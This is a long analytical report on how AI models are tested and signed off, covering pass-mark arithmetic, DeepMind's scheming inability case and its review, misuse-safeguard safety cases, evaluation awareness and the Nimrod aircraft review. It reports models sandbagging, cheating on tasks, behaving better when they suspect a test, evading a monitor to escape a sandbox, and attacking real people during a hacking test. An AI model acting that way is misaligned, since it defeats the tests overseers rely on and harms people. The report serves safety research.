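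Rules sometimes need to change for good reasons, such as an error in the graders' answer key. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the researchers could depart from their rules if they logged the change and the reason, but an unlogged change voided the test. Their first large run started 18 seconds after they stored the rules, and they completed the formal approval afterwards with a dated note. A timestamp like this proves that the rules came before the results, but not that anyone independent had read them, so a closure rule should also name who signs.

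Approval should lapse when conditions change, even slightly. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had three AI agents play a game in which they had to contribute enough to a common fund to survive. In most versions, one agent was eliminated after each failed round. Removing the richest agent was the safest of five versions for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents on average, but the least safe for four other models, one of which lost 58%. Wording also affected who was eliminated. In one-round games with another model, the poorest agent was eliminated 22% of the time when the instructions didn't say who would lose and 81% of the time when they did, although the payoffs were identical. Chen therefore certifies a version only for one setting and one group of models, and requires a new certification after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rule.

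### Setting the pass mark from costs

The example rule asks for 915 requests because of a calculation by Kaur, which turns Rudner's point into arithmetic. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Let $O$ be the odds that the model is unsafe before testing, and $\Lambda$ the factor by which a clean result multiplies those odds. Releasing the model is the cheaper bet if

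$$P(\text{unsafe}) \times L \le P(\text{acceptable}),$$

which means that the odds after testing must be at most $1/L$. Those odds are $O \times \Lambda$, so the clean result must satisfy

$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L \times O}.$$

If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, then $L = 100$ and $O = 1$, and a clean result has to cut the odds a hundredfold. With an unsafe harm rate of 1 in 100 and an acceptable rate of half that, this takes the 915 clean trials calculated earlier. With an unsafe rate of 1 in 10,000 and an acceptable rate again half that, it takes 92,097.

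By the same formula, 300 clean tests divide the odds by about 4.5, so someone who starts from even odds should release the model only if a wrong release would be at most 4.5 times as bad as a needless delay. That ratio seems far too low for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

This table gives the number of clean trials needed for other costs and starting odds, with an unsafe harm rate of 1 in 100:

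| Loss ratio | 10% likely to be unsafe | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 458 | 894 |
| 100 | 478 | 915 | 1,351 |
| 10,000 | 1,393 | 1,829 | 2,265 |

Starting from even odds, making a mistake 100 times worse, which raises the loss ratio from 100 to 10,000, doubles the number of trials needed, while testing for a harm ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. A committee with limited time should therefore argue less about the exact loss ratio and more about how rare a harm the test must be able to detect.

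The starting odds matter most when the stakes are low. A developer who thinks a model is 90% likely to be acceptable, and that a mistake would be only ten times as bad as a delay, needs just 21 clean trials. Almost all of that developer's confidence predates the test. Kaur's reporting template therefore includes the loss ratio and the starting odds alongside the threshold, so that readers can see how much each contributed to the conclusion.

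Better tests make the standard easier to meet. If the red team failed in two independent campaigns with success rates of 90% and 10%, the evidence would fall just short of the standard that takes 915 prompts to meet. A third failed campaign would bring it easily over.

The formula doesn't determine who should choose the loss ratio $L$. A developer loses sales during a delay, while most of the harm from a biological attack falls on other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will set a lower ratio than the public would, and so a lower pass mark. This is a good reason to have someone else set the ratio, or at least to make the developer publish it.

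### Repeating a test until it passes

A developer has reason to set the pass mark before the results come in, because people who have seen a failure can look for ways around it. The calculation of the right pass mark would be the same afterwards.

The simplest way is to run the test again. Suppose a test passes an unsafe model 5% of the time, as 299 prompts do for a model with a harm rate of 1%. If the model fails, the developer leaves it unchanged and repeats the test with fresh prompts, up to ten times in all. The chance that the unsafe model passes at least once is

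$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

If the developer makes ten attempts and reports only the one that passed, readers will think the chance of a false pass was 5% when it was 40%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each attempt would need 525 clean prompts instead of 299.

Other ways of retrying are harder to spot. The developer could replace a strict grader, drop a group of prompts as unrealistic, or describe the failed run as a pilot. Any of these might be justified. But developers look for problems with a test mostly after their model fails it, so they miss the faults that would have helped the model pass. Prosecutors could similarly keep putting the same person on trial until a jury convicted, but the rule against double jeopardy mostly prevents this.

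Statisticians disagree about whether retrying changes what the evidence means. Suppose two developers each get 300 clean results from 300 tests on the first attempt. One had planned to make only one attempt, while the other had planned to make up to ten, stopping once the model passed.

On Mayo's error-statistical view, the second developer's pass is much weaker evidence. A test's severity depends on how often the whole procedure would pass an unsafe model, and this procedure would do so 40% of the time. On the likelihood view, the two results are equally good evidence, because the evidence consists of what happened and how probable each hypothesis made it, not what the second developer would have done after a failure.

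The likelihood view doesn't excuse a developer who hides failures. Suppose nine runs produced three harmful answers each and the tenth was clean. The full record is 27 harmful answers in 3,000 tests, which favours a harm rate of 1% over one of 0.5% by about 42 to 1. Someone who holds the likelihood view would conclude from the full record that the model is probably dangerous, but from the tenth run alone that it probably isn't.

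So both sides want every run recorded, but they disagree about plans that nobody had to carry out. The error-statistical view has a practical advantage for regulators, who can't be sure of seeing every run, because a rule that fixes the number of attempts and has an outsider count them makes runs harder to hide. Kaur likewise wants developers to register the categories of harm, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy.

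### Retesting after a failure

Developers should be able to fix a fault and try again, so a ban on second attempts would be too harsh. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) examined how much testing the repaired system should face. Their work followed discussions about emergency shutdown software for a nuclear reactor.

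The software had to fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, meaning situations that require a shutdown. The utility owned a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and handling about 4,600 of them without a failure would give 99% confidence that the software met the target. If the software failed during the test, engineers would have to find and remove the fault. One proposal was to then repeat the same test on the repaired software, treating it as a new system. This seemed cautious because the software got no credit for the demands it had handled before failing.

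Littlewood and Wright showed that restarting the test after a failure isn't always cautious. An early failure is evidence against the software and perhaps against the people who wrote it, and restarting discards that evidence. A system that nobody repairs will also pass if the same test is repeated enough times.

They propose instead to carry the whole record forward. They first treat every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update after each demand. Testing ends when there is a 99% probability that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. We can call this the bound rule. It requires 4,602 demands if there are no failures, and 6,635 in total if there is one. Software that fails on its 1,000th demand must therefore handle another 5,635 without failing, and software that fails on its first must handle another 6,634.

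But if the failure comes on the 4,602nd demand, only 2,033 more are needed, so software that has just failed a test gets an easier one. Littlewood and Wright found this unsatisfactory. Their deeper objection to the bound rule was that being 99% sure the failure rate is below one in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and the bound doesn't limit how much higher. People then tend to treat the failure rate as if it were one in 1,000.

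Their alternative, which we can call the prediction rule, is based on how the software will do next. From the same starting point, the probability that the next $m$ demands will all succeed after $N$ successes and no failures is

$$\frac{N+1}{N+1+m}.$$

After 4,602 successes, there is about a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will succeed too, so Littlewood and Wright use a 99% chance of 46 further successes as a requirement that starts with a test of the same length. By the same formula, after 300 clean tests of the chat model, the chance that the next 300 similar requests will all get harmless answers is 301/601, or about 50%.

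The two rules demand very different amounts of testing once the software has failed:

| Failures so far | Total demands under the bound rule | Total demands under the prediction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the prediction rule, software that fails on its 1,000th demand needs another 8,229 successes. Even if it fails on the last demand of the first test, it needs another 4,627, slightly more than the first test required. Littlewood and Wright prove that a failure always makes the next test longer than the previous one, and recommend the prediction rule for safety-critical systems.

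Both rules use only the totals, so one failure in 6,635 demands leads to the same conclusion wherever it occurs, which fits the likelihood view. An error statistician would also want to know how often inadequate software eventually passes. Suppose a piece of software has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands and repairs don't change it. Under the bound rule, it has a 1% chance of passing the first test and about a 2% chance of passing one of the first three, and the chance keeps rising with more attempts. Under the prediction rule, the chance stays at about 1.05% however many times it is tested. The prediction rule should therefore satisfy both error statisticians and those who hold the likelihood view.

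Both rules assume that a repair never makes the software worse, and Littlewood and Wright knew of no easy way to model one that does. The assumption is harder to defend for a chat model than for a reactor program, where an engineer may change only a few lines. After retraining a chat model, the developer may have to run a longer test and also recheck for dangers that were ruled out in the old version.

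### Teams that kept to their rules

In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested a popular way to save computing power on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought. The method repeatedly asks the model for its current answer and stops it once the answers agree. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions against three standards that they had fixed beforehand. To meet the strictest, a version could lose at most one percentage point of accuracy and had to save at least 10% of the text, with some saving in at least 80% of the test environments.

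No version met any of the three standards. The best version that stayed within the strictest limit on accuracy saved 0.2%. Mo and colleagues reported this result instead of relaxing the standards, as they had committed to do.

Mo and colleagues could easily have found a success if they had chosen their criteria afterwards. On the problems used for training, 478 versions had met the strictest standard. Mo and colleagues had also decided in advance to give each test environment equal weight. If they had given each problem equal weight instead, the best version within the accuracy limit would have saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. With that weighting and a slightly lower threshold, they could have announced a success. However, readers can trust the commitment only as far as they trust the record of it, which Mo and colleagues kept in their own files, with no outside registry.

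When nothing passes a standard, it helps to check whether anything could have. Mo and colleagues ran a rival method that stops when the model is confident of its answer. In the main text they report that it met all three standards, losing 0.33 points of accuracy and saving 28% under the strictest one, but in an appendix they report that nothing met the strictest standard there either. If the main text is right, the strictest standard was demanding but possible to meet.

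Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, found a standard that was impossible to meet. Zheng planted profitable trading strategies among worthless ones and checked which of them a set of statistical criteria would admit. At first the criteria rejected everything, including the strongest planted strategies, because they mistakenly used each strategy's total return, and swings in the whole market hid the strategy's own contribution. Once Zheng measured returns relative to the market, the criteria picked out a planted strategy in 98% of runs with strong signals. Without the planted strategies, a user would probably have concluded that the candidates were bad.

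Zheng also compared the criteria with a coin flip that admitted strategies equally often. Any rule that rejects nearly everything will make few false admissions, so a low count doesn't show that the rule separates good strategies from bad ones. The corrected criteria beat the coin when signals were weak, but in the tests on real market data they admitted nothing in at least 93% of those weak-signal runs. With strong signals they were no improvement on picking the best performer, which was almost always right. An AI developer could run the same check by applying its own closure rule to models known to be safe or unsafe.

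The rule in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) is closer to a deployment decision. Wu runs a system of AI agents that produces daily reports, and built a monitor to catch errors that the agents had turned into plausible text. At first the monitor ran in the background, and its findings had no effect. Wu wanted to connect it to the system's quality scores and alerts, but worried that someone who had built a monitor would be too keen to switch it on.

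Wu therefore registered three conditions before reading the trial data. The monitor must have no recurring false alarm left unfixed. It must have either caught a real error or had a period without any alarms. It must use almost no resources on days when it finds nothing. The monitor raised no alarms in 26 days, met all three conditions, and went live.

The monitor then raised no alarms in the 12 live days that Wu could count. Under the registered rules, Wu reported the share of alarms that were correct as undefined, because there were no alarms to judge. A less careful developer might have reported it as 100%. The rules also excluded the first live day. An audit later found that on that day the monitor's findings had no effect on the scores they were supposed to change.

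### What following the rule leaves open

Wu followed the rule honestly, but the monitor it approved may not be much use. In offline tests, the monitor had caught all six examples of errors it was designed for and none of four new kinds. The second condition could not detect this weakness, because a monitor that never raises an alarm will always have a quiet period. Wu could reasonably defend such a lenient condition, since a quiet monitor does little harm and one setting would switch it off again. The same condition would be reckless for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

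Following the rule gave Wu authority to switch the monitor on and prevented anyone from redefining success afterwards. Signing under a rule also makes clear who is responsible for what. If the head of safety releases the chat model after a failed test, the head of safety is at fault. If the model passes and causes harm anyway, investigators can ask who chose the tests and set the pass mark, and on what grounds.

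But none of this makes an unsafe model less likely to pass. Zhu and Chang warn that people may copy a threshold into a new setting without checking it there, and that a passed test can create false assurance. If the developer's rule had required only ten clean requests, a model with a harm rate of 1% would have passed about 90% of the time. The developer could have registered that rule a year in advance, allowed a single attempt, hired an outside laboratory, obtained every signature, and still released an unsafe model to the public.

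## Whether tests on AI models could have found the failure

The tests that AI developers use are harder to judge than a rule that asks for only ten clean requests, which nobody would seriously defend. Every view except the most sceptical depends on these tests being able to expose a dangerous model.

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that a model was safe because it had failed at certain tasks. The same year, researchers at Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere sketched a safety case for a model that is capable of harm and whose safeguards testers can break.

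### The case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

An AI model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In May 2025, DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because it is very hard to show that a model has no hidden goals, DeepMind made an inability argument. It allowed that Gemini might have such goals, but argued that the model lacked the skill to do severe harm with them.

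It turns on two abilities. Stealth means acting against the overseers' wishes without their noticing. Situational awareness means knowing relevant facts about oneself and one's surroundings, such as being a language model that runs on a company's servers, and being able to use them. Let $H$ be severe harm from scheming, $S$ stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and $A$ basic situational awareness. The argument is then

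$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

If severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, the model can't cause severe harm. The argument is deductively valid, so a critic has to dispute one of its premises.

DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing the model with an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need to be about as stealthy as those people. DeepMind also cited earlier papers on why a scheming model would have to understand its situation.

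The second premise rests on stand-in tasks, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. In the stealth tasks, the model had to do things like cover up its own actions or get prohibited content past an automatic monitor. In most of the situational awareness tasks, it had to notice that it couldn't finish a job without changing a configuration file. DeepMind found that Gemini did worse than people at the stealth tasks and failed the situational awareness tasks, and concluded that it was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. In tests like these, failure is the reassuring result, since success would reveal the dangerous ability.

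The second premise gives DeepMind two chances to be right. Someone who was 80% sure that Gemini lacked stealth, and independently 80% sure that it lacked situational awareness, could be 96% sure that it lacked at least one. But the two judgements aren't independent if the model might be failing on purpose, because it could do that in both sets of tests.

### Severe harm without stealth

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes what six reviewers from outside the company found when they examined this case. Each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of about four person-months. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, the framework built on removing doubts, and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the bias of people defending their own product.

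The reviewers thought well of much of the case. The claim was clear, the evaluations were thoughtful, and DeepMind had published the tests for others to use. DeepMind had also been open about weaknesses. It had already raised ten of the twenty doubts on the reviewers' final list, including that a model might act too fast for human overseers or deliberately underperform.

The reviewers' most concrete objection is to the first premise. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated two billion dollars or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over 460 million dollars after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Nobody at either company was hiding anything, but they had access to a powerful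 system and the usual checks failed.

Knight Capital is the weaker example because its losses fall short of the threshold for severe harm. The reviewers set that threshold themselves, at a billion dollars in losses, a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties, because DeepMind had not said what counts as severe. The CrowdStrike outage meets the threshold, but it was an accident, and DeepMind's argument is about scheming. It still matters because if an honest mistake can get through review and crash millions of computers, sabotage that looks like a mistake might too. A saboteur who needs only one bad update has to go unnoticed only until it ships, which surely takes less skill than deceiving colleagues for years.

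The reviewers also describe ways a model's surroundings could make up for the abilities it lacks. A prompt may contain documents that tell the model where it is running, so it doesn't have to work this out. A series of file reads and small configuration changes may each look harmless to a monitor but add up to something harmful. An engineer may also give a coding agent far too much access by mistake, and the agent may then need neither ability.

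DeepMind could answer some of this by narrowing its claim. In the diagram of its argument, DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", without mentioning scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. They recommend limiting the claim to scheming or adding arguments that cover the other routes to harm. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but accidents and misuse would then need a separate argument.

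### From failed tasks to missing abilities

Even if severe harm does require both abilities, failing the tasks may not show that Gemini lacks one of them. The reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if Gemini lacked the ability than if it had it. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it would lack them in real use.

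One reason is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks require the model to recognise that a configuration file is blocking it, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests instead of eleven. This is a smaller version of the problem with correlated prompts. The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tasks informative, the ones about covering up actions and evading a monitor. They thought two others counted slightly against DeepMind's claim.

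A model can also understand its situation and still fail a task because it gives up too soon, uses its tools badly or chooses not to touch the file. DeepMind's tasks record what the model did, so these failures are hard to distinguish from ones caused by a lack of understanding. The tasks also mostly test the model alone and within one session, whereas an employee might use it with long-term memory, access to company systems and weeks of notes.

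The reviewers considered turning these judgements into likelihood ratios but gave no figures in their main results, because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". The problem lay in the inputs rather than the formula. Kaur's version requires the rate at which the test catches models that have the flaw, and nobody had measured this for DeepMind's tasks. The closest substitute for a positive control was the comparison with people, who presumably have the abilities in question. DeepMind acknowledged that its human results were few and noisy.

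### The counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which argue that DeepMind hasn't justified its conclusion, not that Gemini would cause severe harm.

The first challenges the tests. Its most serious point is that a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind had listed this doubt but, according to the reviewers, didn't rule it out. Sandbagging is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model needs some situational awareness to realise that it should fail them. A model with a little would pass, but a model that fails could either have none or have a lot and be failing on purpose, and the test can't distinguish these two cases.

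A developer who tests every generation of models has some protection from this, because scores should rise before they fall, and a sudden drop in a more capable model would be a warning. But a single training run might take a model from the first group straight to the last. DeepMind's published case also has no plan for detecting when its tests have stopped working.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight. Colleagues can read the few changes an employee writes each day, but thousands of copies of one model can write more code than anyone could check, and they may all make the same mistake. Reviewers get tired, face deadlines and learn to trust a system that is usually right. DeepMind itself had pointed out that companies have a financial incentive to oversee AI less closely than they oversee staff.

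According to the third, tests of a product are never enough when failure could be severe. Aviation and nuclear regulators also ask how a company built the system, who checked the work and how the company manages safety. DeepMind's safety case includes almost none of this information.

DeepMind may have filled some of the gaps in work it didn't publish. The reviewers had little contact with the company beyond clarifying the main claim and inviting comments on a draft, and they couldn't see any internal hazard analysis. They also judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. They say the case's shortcomings reflect the state of the field, which seems fair to DeepMind. But it also means the best public example of an inability argument doesn't meet the standard that other industries would apply.

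DeepMind meant its conclusion to cover only Gemini's immediate successors, over about four months. The conclusion relies on models lacking planning and awareness of context, abilities that developers keep adding because they also make a model more useful. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI tests in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox past a monitor that saw only their actions. In the least protected version of the test, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. Still, a developer would now find it harder to argue that a leading model lacks stealth.

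### Putting a price on breaking the safeguards

A developer can't use an inability argument for a model that has the dangerous skill. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Only its safeguards could prevent this: training to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. The developer has to show that the assistant adds less than some amount of risk, $T$.

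A red team tries to get past the safeguards. The developer records how long each tester takes to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests, rather than whether the team succeeds. The developer then adds time for the accounts that testers would have lost to bans, and combines the results into a curve that shows how much effort it takes to get a given amount of forbidden help.

The next step turns effort into risk. Suppose $a$ people a year make a serious attempt to cause the harm, and a successful attempt does damage $D$ on average. Let $f(t)$ describe how long people are willing to keep trying, and $p(t)$ the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The expected damage per year is

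$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates $R$ with and without the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. The safeguards affect $R$ through $p(t)$. If someone would need ten weeks to reach a certain chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add twenty weeks, they reach that chance after thirty.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 people make an attempt each year, and that anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. If an attempt takes ten weeks with an unprotected assistant and half of them would persist that long, there are five successes a year. If safeguards lengthen an attempt to thirty weeks and only two people would persist that long, there are 0.2. If there would have been 0.1 successes a year without any assistant, the safeguarded one adds 0.1 a year, or one a decade. The developer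 can deploy if the damage from that is below $T$.

The red team in this example beat the safeguards every time, yet the developer still reached a positive conclusion. Each success measured how much work an attack takes, so the safety case didn't depend on the red team failing. If the testers had never succeeded, the developer would have learnt only that an attack takes at least as long as they spent trying.

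Governments already collect figures of this kind. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that AISI's testers found a way past every system they examined, but that the time they took to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. By the formula, several hours is still very little, because it would hardly deter someone prepared to work for ten weeks, though a novice would probably need longer than AISI's experts.

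### What the estimate assumes

The measured effort is useful only if real attackers couldn't break the safeguards much faster, and a red team that doesn't try hard would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, earn large sums for succeeding and own no shares in the developer.

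The model also treats attempts as independent, which stops being true once somebody publishes a method that works for everyone. An attack could then suddenly take much less effort. So the developer keeps paying people to look for weaknesses after release, updates the risk estimate, and has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate passes $T$. In one simulation, the risk took three months to pass the threshold after the safeguards failed completely, because an attack takes a novice so long. A developer who can react within one month would be in time. The argument wouldn't work for a harm that someone could cause in a few days or with a handful of requests.

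It also assumes that the assistant adds no serious risk except in the way the developer studied, just as the developer's argument assumes that its list of three dangers is complete. The evidence for this assumption, and for most of the numbers in the formula, is expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that choosing every number cautiously could produce constant false alarms. Such an estimate is still easier to challenge than a bare verdict of "safe", because a critic can change one number and see whether the conclusion holds.

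Another premise is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues support this partly by saying that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That was reasonable to write in 2025, but it no longer holds up well.

### Models that recognise tests

In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching.

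The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they consider that they may be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being in a test have little effect on what they do. It also cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they thought their answers were being observed and when they thought they were not. The rates differed by more than one percentage point in only five of the models.

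Other experiments found large effects. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* summarises a 2025 study of training against scheming in which researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing the thought that the situation was a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it in other runs lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Reassuring test results from older models may also tell us little about newer ones. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

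peralice also came close to accepting a false pass. On a benchmark of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, a third as often as the next best model, and peralice briefly wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. But on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which nobody had built as a trap, Fable 5.2 cheated.

Anthropic has looked for the effect inside its models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. These figures can't be compared directly with AISI's 96%, which comes from a different test and counts any consideration of the possibility of being tested. cheema objects that Anthropic barely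 estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and a reader of a safety case needs to know this.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, saw so much test awareness in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

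### What recognition does to a clean result

Suppose that the chat model would give a harmful answer to 1% of weapons requests, but always answers safely when it classifies a request as a likely test. If it classifies 96% of the test requests this way, it will give harmful answers to only 0.04% of them. Its chance of completing 300 tests without a harmful answer then rises from about 5% to about 89%. The testers would need roughly 7,500 safe answers to get the evidence that 300 would provide if the model classified none of the requests as likely tests. If all the test requests share a recognizable feature, such as an unnaturally tidy format, the model may classify every one as a likely test, and then no number of tests will help.

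The model's suspicions in real use matter just as much. Let $r_t$ be the share of test requests on which it holds back because it suspects a test, and $r_u$ the share of real requests on which it does so. If the requests are otherwise alike, then

$$\text{harm rate in use} = \frac{1-r_u}{1-r_t} \times \text{harm rate in tests}.$$

With $r_t$ at 96% and $r_u$ at zero, the ratio is 25, so the 1% ceiling from 300 clean tests becomes 25%. But if the model is equally suspicious of real users, it would be no worse in use than in the tests, so the ratio is 1 and the ceiling stays at 1%. To decide how much to discount a clean result, we therefore need to know, besides the 96% figure, how often the model is suspicious in real use and how often it acts on that suspicion.

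When a model suspects that it is being tested, bad behaviour is much stronger evidence than good behaviour. The model may be behaving well only because of the suspicion, whereas bad behaviour still shows that it can and sometimes will behave badly. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought that nothing was real.

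### Tests that would count again

One remedy is to make tests harder to spot. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how well a model tells test transcripts from real ones, and how easily models recognise a particular benchmark. A developer could use it to discard the most obvious tests and to report, alongside every clean result, how detectable the remaining tests are. Test writers will probably have to keep making tests harder to spot, since models keep getting better at spotting them.

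Testers can also measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, as peralice did, by running the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. If the hint changes nothing, suspicion probably matters little. This works poorly for a model that already suspects a test without the hint, because it will be on its best behaviour in both runs.

A more promising approach is to read and adjust the model's internal activity. In all six open models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers, researchers could tell better than chance from this activity whether the model was under evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity during a test, and it behaved as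 it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation unless the model is open. Apollo Research (2026) reports that several companies have voluntarily given some outside evaluators access to models before deployment. However, evaluators who can use a model can't necessarily adjust its internal activity.

Hua's model is also a suitable positive control because it hides its flaw. An ordinary positive control shows its flaw openly, so it can't be used to measure how well a test detects a hidden one. To measure that, a developer would train copies of the chat model to help with weapons except when the input looks like a test, then count how many the red team catches. In December 2025, AISI did something similar for deliberate underperformance, using an auditing game to evaluate ten methods of detecting it.

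When a safety case argues that a model is unable to do something, training the model to succeed at the stand-in tasks also makes it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose. This training doesn't help with a claim about how the model chooses to behave, because it changes that behaviour.

Suppose the red team catches 18 of 20 copies that the developer built to hide from tests, and then finds nothing wrong with the real model. That clean result would be decent evidence, by the same arithmetic as before. But the developer decided how the copies would hide, and a model that learnt to recognise tests by itself may do it in a way that nobody thought to copy. In the 25 interviews behind AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, experts disagreed about whether staged tests of misbehaviour are meaningful evidence at all.

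## Whether sign-off has worked for aircraft and driverless vehicles

AI developers have not been signing off models long enough to show how well formal approval works. The Royal Air Force, NASA and the makers of driverless vehicles have longer records, and we know what happened after some of their approvals.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet eighteen months earlier. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the Secretary of State for Defence and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

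The danger was a hot pipe at the bottom of the fuselage, in a bay that fuel could reach. Haddon-Cave has no doubt that this pipe lit the fire, as he writes in his executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The safety case listed the danger as Hazard H73.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work. The Ministry of Defence's Integrated Project Team, which looked after the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The whole job took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's figures, which Hugh Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*.

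BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups, so the percentages can't be added. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed without having read any of the reports. The wing commander who signed the safety case had "failed to check carefully and query what he was signing", in words Pennington quotes. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the signing took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

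The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". The procedure resembles the step in Assurance 2.0 where someone accepts a residual doubt, but Haddon-Cave found that the team had judged the outstanding risks on a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis".

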